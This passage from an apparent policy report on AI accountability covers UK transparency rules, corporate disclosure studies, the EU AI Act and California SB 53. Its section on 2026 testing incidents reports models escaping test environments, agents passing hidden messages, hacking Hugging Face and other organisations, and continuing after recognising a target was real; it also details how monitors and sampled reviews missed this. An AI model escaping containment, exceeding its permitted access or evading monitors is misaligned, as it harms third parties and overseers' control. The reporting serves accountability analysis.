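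Employers can check for this kind of bias without relying on the model's explanation by submitting the same CVs under different names and comparing the results, as Karvonen and Marks did. They could also use the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and make the decision with a published formula. The candidate could then check the calculation and spot any facts the model had extracted wrongly.

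### Where British law leaves a gap

The law requires deployers to explain some automated decisions, so not all of these explanations are voluntary. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the rules in force in Britain since 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions that a system makes using personal data and without meaningful human involvement. People affected have the right to receive information about the decision, make their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome.

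These particular rights do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the result. In the loan example, the applicant would have them if the lender's software refused the loan by itself, but not if an employee properly considered the score of 2 and then refused it. An explanation might matter just as much to the applicant in the second case, but how much the lender explains would depend more on other laws and its own policy.

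Huq argues that older case law should partly fill this gap for public authorities. Officials already have a duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. In his view, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would also help officials explain their decisions, because an official who knows nothing about the system can tell the applicant little beyond what it recommended.

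### Britain's register of government algorithms

The British government has tried both voluntary and mandatory ways of telling the public about its algorithms. It published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, a year after a scandal over an algorithm that estimated school exam grades. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the standard as a template in which public bodies explain how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records in an online register.

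The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary at first, and very few public bodies used it. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become a requirement for central departments. By May 2025 public bodies had published 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). They had therefore published only about six in the two and a half years before that.

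The announcement alone seems to have achieved little. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the announcement. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published the following month, set out in detail which organisations and tools the requirement covered. Most of the 53 new records must have come after the *Guardian*'s report.

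The government later gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, and they did so, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The register had 125 records by about April 2026.

This is good evidence that the requirement made a difference, because public bodies filled in the same kind of record before and after it. A new government took office in July 2024, and departments were probably using more algorithms by 2025, but neither is likely to fully explain the rise from six records in two and a half years to 53 in one year. The requirement was a government policy and not a law, so getting departments to publish took an instruction, clear rules and a deadline, but no threat of a fine.

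The register is still far from complete. The end-of-year target did not include arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers), although the mandatory policy applies to them too. Organisations in the wider public sector are only "encouraged" to take part, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a local council's chatbot as an example of a suitable tool, but the council can decide not to register it. Departments also identify their own tools, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have missed any.

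Another of the government's examples is a machine learning tool that scores people to help a department decide whether they are eligible for benefits. A claimant could learn from the register that such a tool existed and roughly how it worked, but not their own score, the data behind it, or whether the department had used the tool in their case. The register therefore meets the OECD's call for general information about AI systems better than its call to explain individual outputs.

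A general record can still help people challenge decisions, because a journalist or a welfare charity can use it to ask about a tool that affects thousands of claimants. In March 2026, officials looked at whether the records had improved public understanding and trust, but the Government Digital Service gives no results in its account of the work.

### What companies publish about their use of AI

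No similar register exists for companies. The largest study of their policies is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including banks, insurers, retailers and energy firms. Most of these companies are better known for using AI than for developing it.

| What the company had published evidence of | Share of companies | Approximate number |
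|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| At least one type of impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| Being able to trace AI's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 460 |
| Following a recognised or other AI governance framework | 13% | 390 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
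| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 70 |

(In one place the study gives 28.7% for companies that follow a framework. This must be a mistake, because 13% fits its other figures.)

Almost everything in the table concerns policies and internal arrangements, which can help people indirectly. For instance, if a bank keeps a register of its models, its staff can find out which one turned down a customer. Only the last row covers the ability to object, and it applies to employees, not customers. Even there, about a quarter of the 70 or so companies relied on a general whistleblowing channel.

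Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO write that companies should tell people when they use AI, explain the results and let people challenge them, but they do not report how many companies do this for customers. Their closest figure is that 16% of companies let users request the deletion of their data and stop AI systems from processing it. This right may be valuable, but the loan applicant could not use it to find out why they were refused.

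The researchers identified 447 companies that publicly said they used AI in human resources, most often in recruitment. Only 7.4% of these, or about 33 companies, reported consulting diversity and inclusion staff on AI projects. The study does not show how many told candidates about the tools, as New York City law requires employers there to do.

Some of what looks like voluntary good practice is also a response to legislation. Of the companies that followed a framework, 53% named the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of those were based outside the EU. Only 12% named NIST's voluntary framework and 10% the ISO/IEC standards. The researchers argue that this supports mandatory reporting, because companies seem more likely to adopt a legally binding framework. Another explanation is that many of these companies sell in Europe and have to comply with the AI Act.

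### Who supplied the answers

The researchers sent companies a survey, but only 14 (about one in 200) took part directly, including SAP, Vodafone and Telefónica. For the rest, a language model searched annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded an answer only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.

This method probably makes companies look worse than they are at dealing with individuals. A bank might send every rejected applicant a clear letter that explains the decision and gives a number to call, but it has little reason to mention the letter in its annual report.

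The same method can make companies look better at governance than they are. In data from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 40% of companies reported oversight by a board or committee. They also cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. The two samples differ, but reported oversight may mean less than it appears to, because a committee can easily be responsible for AI and seldom discuss it.

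Companies' own survey answers tend to be even more flattering. A company with a good AI programme is more likely to reply, and the person who fills in the form often works on that programme. They may know that an appeals policy exists but not how often staff follow it, and they have little reason to mention that customers can't reach anyone by phone. The researchers based their published case studies largely on what the participating companies told them, and they note that the case studies are not independently verified.

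Surveying rejected applicants would be a more reliable test. Researchers could also submit test applications and count how many companies gave specific reasons, disclosed the data they had used and reconsidered a decision when someone pointed out an error. Journalists tested AI labels in a similar way.

### Technology companies under pressure from investors

Technology companies publish more than companies in general, but the pattern is similar. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social issues, assesses 200 of the most influential technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms operators and online platforms. Its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of them had published AI principles, but only 38 had committed to an international or regional framework and 24 explained how they governed AI internally.

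Of these measures, commitment to a framework is the most relevant to voluntary principles, because the OECD's and the G20's both count. But according to WikiRate, which publishes the data, the EU's AI Act also counts, although it is a law, and a company needs only a formal public document to qualify. It does not have to show that it explains decisions to anyone.

None of the 200 companies showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems, which would examine who a system might harm and how. WikiRate's requirements for such an assessment include describing its scope, identifying the people affected and the risks to them, consulting stakeholders and monitoring the effects throughout the system's life. A company that met most of these requirements would still have failed. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technology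 it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

Companies also disclose little about what AI means for their own staff. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) found that only 26 of the 200 companies mentioned the workforce or employment in connection with AI, and only one explicitly said that AI might displace jobs.

The number of companies with published principles grew from 52 in September 2023 to 71 a year later and then to 77. Investors may have contributed to this growth. In September 2022, a coalition of 32 investors began asking 44 technology companies to publish principles, and 19 of the companies did so within about a year and a half, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

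The timing is consistent with the campaign having had an effect, since only one of 100 companies had published its first principles between the 2020 and 2021 assessments. Some companies also told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or sped up their decision. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the campaign started, which gave technology companies a new reason to publish something about AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which runs the coalition and so has an interest in the campaign's success, describes the link between the campaign and companies' publication of principles as a correlation.

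Nine companies published their first principles in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Uber, whose software matches drivers with passengers, still had none, although it was willing to talk to the investors.

Since February 2024 the coalition has also asked companies how they put their principles into practice. That information is closer to what a rejected applicant needs, but harder to get. By late November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies that investors had contacted since 2022 had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively taking part.

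## The 2026 testing incidents and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, which neither company had intended. The OECD's accountability principle calls on companies to take responsibility when something goes wrong. The incidents show how quickly these two companies found out about the break-ins, whom they told and what they changed. Ten weeks after the first disclosure, six companies signed a new voluntary commitment at the White House that calls for outside auditors.

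### What happened

Developers test their models' hacking ability to learn which safeguards to add before release. They often run these tests without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, so the test environment has to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, several test environments failed to do this.

The most serious case involved OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how several models, mainly a research model that the company never planned to release, bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had set up AI agents to work on separate tasks, but they found a way to leave messages for each other and shared what they had learned. Many were stuck on a very hard hacking test, and some looked for the answers on outside services.

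In mid-July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a research computing cluster inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which three models attacked three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. It eventually identified the company as real but continued. Another model published malicious software that ran on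 15 real systems. The third stopped after concluding that its target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project during a test in July. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta also disclosed a testing incident, and Anthropic later reported a fourth case (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed a separate incident the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, saying it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

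### Who found the incidents, and how fast

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models first break into another organisation's systems | 9 July | April |
| Company links its models to the break-ins | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company notifies those affected | By 21 July (Hugging Face) | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Company publishes a longer account | 26 August | 31 August |

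Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. It began containing the damage and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's investigation started with a security alert three days later. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's side, but readers could easily have missed that Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first.

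OpenAI disclosed its role within a day or so of understanding what had happened, but it had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, eight weeks before the announcement, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents' messages but decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

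OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. So the company had the information it needed, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The failure may have gone higher up. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

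None of these warnings appeared in the July announcement, which OpenAI described as preliminary. They came out five weeks later, in the longer account and a technical report. It was reasonable to publish early and add details later, but an outsider who judged OpenAI only on the speed of its first announcement would have judged it too favourably.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of voluntary accountability, because the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. It began notifying the organisations three days after identifying the incidents and told the public three days after that.

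However, Anthropic checked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. The earliest incidents were about three months old by then. This suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another's, which supports voluntary reporting, but also that a developer may not check until a rival has had an embarrassing failure.

### What the records showed

Both companies did well on traceability, the record-keeping that the OECD's accountability principle calls for. OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning, actions and results, and could reconstruct the break-in day by day. Its repair in early July deleted the agents' messages as a side effect, before the people in charge knew what the messages were, but OpenAI could still date the first one to 12 May.

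The records also helped explain the agents' behavior. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Agents that could not solve a task, and had no good way to give up, took increasingly risky steps. A company can respond to such a finding by removing impossible tasks, which it could not have done if it had kept only the final scores.

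Records are of little use if nobody reads them. Anthropic's incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The company later admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

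Yet Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look for this problem. The search was evidently not very hard, and the company could have run one in the spring.

The companies' explanations of their own records also need checking. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A month later, after the British case, it described two alignment problems alongside the security failure: the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its account in a way that reflected worse on its product, but it was also the organisation with the most to gain from the milder first version.

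Both companies involved outside reviewers. OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. Anthropic planned to give METR access to all the transcripts for a review. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript to the public and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

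### What the companies repaired

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. By the end of August it had built a monitor that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets online. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

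- block internet access by default, and verify this before every test
- have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision before the real test begins
- confirm that each task can be solved
- state in the instructions which systems the model may and may not touch
- monitor the model throughout, and stop the test if it goes beyond those limits

These are far more precise than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments. An inspector could verify whether the internet check before a given test was recorded.

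OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, delayed some training and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It is also spending more on automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Its technical report lists a plan to centralise and strengthen incident response. This is probably the most relevant fix, because the warnings before the July break-in had reached different people.

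The evidence for all these repairs comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research investigated why the models misbehaved but did not check whether the new controls work.

### Whether anyone had to report

Neither company's first announcement cites a rule that required the company to publish it. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents, so a legal duty may still have applied. But the companies appear to have decided for themselves what to publish and when.

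The G7's code of conduct calls on developers to report incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports under it. But the code sets no deadline, and neither company mentioned it when announcing the break-ins. This makes it hard to credit the disclosures to the code or any other voluntary commitment. OpenAI had a more immediate reason to come forward, because Hugging Face was already investigating.

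Outsiders also cannot count incidents, because reporting is voluntary. Anthropic encouraged other developers to review their own tests, but they did not have to. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, had incidents and not disclosed them, or never checked.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch that President Trump held for technology executives. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

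Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
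3. **An external auditor or evaluator**, independent of the company, that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The second layer directly addresses OpenAI's failure to follow up properly on the agents' behaviour, which the company had detected in May and June. A team responsible for checking how each alert was handled might have stopped the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face.

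But Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several signatories already had some of these layers. OpenAI had controls meant to isolate its models, a security team and a Safety and Security Committee, and the break-in still happened. The accord may therefore change more at companies that started with less. xAI may be one of them, since the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure there linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

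Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, largely wrote the accord. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that he came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He sent round a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support and, along with administration officials, helped shape the text.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, so they do not seem to object to voluntary promises in general. Microsoft's absence leaves a considerable gap because it is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Apple and IBM, which had also made the 2023 commitments, did not sign either.

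The September accord, which is public, was at least the second voluntary arrangement in two months. In early August the White House agreed with leading developers on a framework for frontier models but kept the rules private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

### The case for the accord and the case against

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in about a week, while Congress would have needed much longer to pass a law. Their models were improving quickly at the time, and 73% of Americans polled that month were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

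The accord also makes particular people responsible. If a company has a checking team and a board committee that receives its reports, directors will find it harder to claim after an incident that they weren't told. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

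Critics focus on enforcement, since the accord has no penalties and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", and the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke it. Barbry considered the audit the strongest part but doubted that it would prevent more incidents. Still, he thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing.

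Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Eight days before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

Even the signatories were restrained. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", and Elon Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to grade each other's homework. Musk's criticism is a little unfair, because the accord calls for an independent auditor, but it fits the plan for the companies to write the standards together.

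The critics are right that the accord relies on pressure from the White House and the public. White House pressure may be weak, because Trump has promised not to stifle the technology and AI executives are among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. If pressure fades, a company can stop complying with few consequences.

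### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
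|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

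The last item is weaker than the rest because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. A company whose committee first meets in March would not have broken its commitment.

The dates make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord. By early January anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and journalists can ask for the name of its auditor. It will take longer to judge whether the roadmap is any good.

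### Compared with the 2023 commitments

Researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments found that the promises were vague, were the same for very different companies, and gave the public no way to verify them. The accord only partly addresses these design faults.

The December dates improve the wording, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. But nobody has defined "robust" controls or said what would count as evidence of them. The "minimum internal standards" could mean a long list of tests or a page of general aims. The 2023 commitments were more specific on some subjects, naming bug bounties and protection against insider threats, for example.

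The accord does little to tailor its promises to each company. It is narrower than the 2023 text because it covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not ask companies without such models to protect model weights. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same four promises as Anthropic. The accord also leaves open how the layers apply to contractors. Anthropic's three incidents happened in an environment that another firm had built, so an auditor who looked only at Anthropic's own systems could have missed the open connection.

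Verification has changed the most. In 2023 companies agreed to outside red-teaming of their models, but no outsider was to check whether they kept their other promises. Under the accord, an auditor should assess their controls and report to independent directors. The accord is weaker on transparency than the 2023 commitments, in which companies agreed to publish safety reports and share information about risks with governments. None of its four layers includes a promise to publish the auditor's findings or to report an incident to anyone outside the company.

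### What an external audit would need

The value of an external audit as evidence depends first on what the auditor can see. An auditor who read only OpenAI's policies would have learned that the company isolated its models during tests. To find the problem, the auditor would have needed the alerts from May and June, the record of the decision to continue, and interviews with the people who made it.

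An auditor should be able to search all the records, not just a sample the company has chosen. Even a random sample can miss failures as rare as Anthropic's, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs. The auditor should also be able to run their own tests. For example, they could plant a fake escape attempt in a test environment and see whether anyone responds.

Independence is harder to arrange. The companies will hire their own auditors, and presumably pay them and be able to replace them, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. It would help if the board committee chose the auditor and both sides published the terms. METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish the terms of their investigation of OpenAI's models.

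The auditor's role also needs to be clear, because an auditor who helps to run a company's safety monitoring cannot judge it independently. The December statement mentions an auditor "to monitor model safety", while under the accord the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Without one, they can report only that the controls seemed reasonable to them, and two auditors could disagree about the same company. The December dates are in an awkward order because companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. This gives auditors time to prepare, but any who help write the standards will later be checking their own work.

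Some standards already exist, and Deutscher mentions one for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The best standard for the accord would probably look more like Anthropic's list for outside testers, with pass-or-fail requirements. If each signatory writes its own standard, a company could pass its audit by setting easy requirements, and readers could not compare the results.

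Finally, someone outside the company has to see the findings. A confidential report to the board may lead to repairs, and companies have good reasons to keep security weaknesses private until they have fixed them, but the public would not learn whether the company kept its promise. A useful summary would state what the auditor examined, which standard they used, which controls failed and whether the company has repaired them. It should also disclose what the company removed. METR was able to disclose this in its November assessment of Anthropic, so readers knew that most of the strongest evidence was missing.

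The companies have not agreed to publish any of this, and they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December could meet every deadline even if the audit is still unfinished a year later.

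## Binding rules and other industries as a comparison

Companies' patchy record on voluntary AI commitments supports legislation only if they comply better with laws. There is little direct evidence on this because most laws on advanced AI are very new. Researchers know much more about other industries, especially American chemical manufacturing, where a trade association has asked its members since 1989 to do more about safety and pollution than the law requires.

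### Europe's optional code and the law beneath it

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. They generally have to document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

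The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to TechInformed. Signatories get more legal certainty, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* explains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

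Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, though the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear immediately. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

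Meta refused to sign any part of the European code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta did sign the White House and Seoul commitments and the September 2026 accord, none of which carries a penalty. Its objections may be sincere, but its choices suggest that it treats signing as more consequential when a regulator may hold it to the commitment.

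For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not investigate or fine developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

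These powers address the main weakness of the scoring studies, which could use only what companies had chosen to publish. If a developer claims to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, the AI Office can ask for the results and run its own tests. But the office has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether they change what developers do.

Wilson Sonsini notes that developers also generally have until August 2027 to provide training-data summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The lack of a summary for a flagship model from May 2025 is therefore not yet evidence that its developer has broken the law.

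Binding rules can also be delayed. New rules to help people recognise AI systems and synthetic content began to apply in August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. But the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, rejected applicants have to rely on other laws or the goodwill of the organisation using the system.

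### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers also may not mislead the public about whether they comply.

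If unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, causes injury or damage, developers generally have 15 days to tell the state. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The law also protects employees who work on AI risk if they report serious dangers or violations. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month. If an employee alleges retaliation, the employer must prove there was none.

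Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes, which include:

- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith
- limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
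- letting developers give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company could face several fines for several violations, but it would probably still worry more about bad publicity.

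Developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but they had also made promises in Seoul, so it is hard to tell how far SB 53 prompted the change. It is also hard to tell whether their conduct is voluntary. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A year earlier, the pause would have been good evidence that OpenAI followed its framework voluntarily, but by 2026 the law required OpenAI to follow it.

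### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, meaning that it might help people cause significant harm. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to keep models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

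OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model.

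The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its framework before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored the bill, found the wording unambiguous. When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the case that month, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

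OpenAI's reading may be right, but a company has a lot of freedom if it can decide what its framework means on the day of a release. SB 53 makes companies' promises enforceable, but companies still write them, and the law doesn't make them clearer. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, summarised the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Unlike with a purely voluntary commitment, however, a public official can now investigate such a dispute and take the company to court.

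### An incident that the law did not cover

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. When a developer does have to report an incident, it tells the state, not the public.

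Legislators had reason to treat tests differently, since developers should look for dangerous behaviour without having to report every example they find. But the exemption makes much less sense once a test damages another company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

In August, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53, warning that compliance would be harder for small companies to afford than for large ones.

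Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could both protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and be necessary for safety. The risk to start-ups depends on who would have to comply, and most would be exempt if the stricter rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes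 it as the first state law to require such audits. These laws will require companies that signed the White House accord to do part of what they promised there.

### A hiring law that employers could ignore

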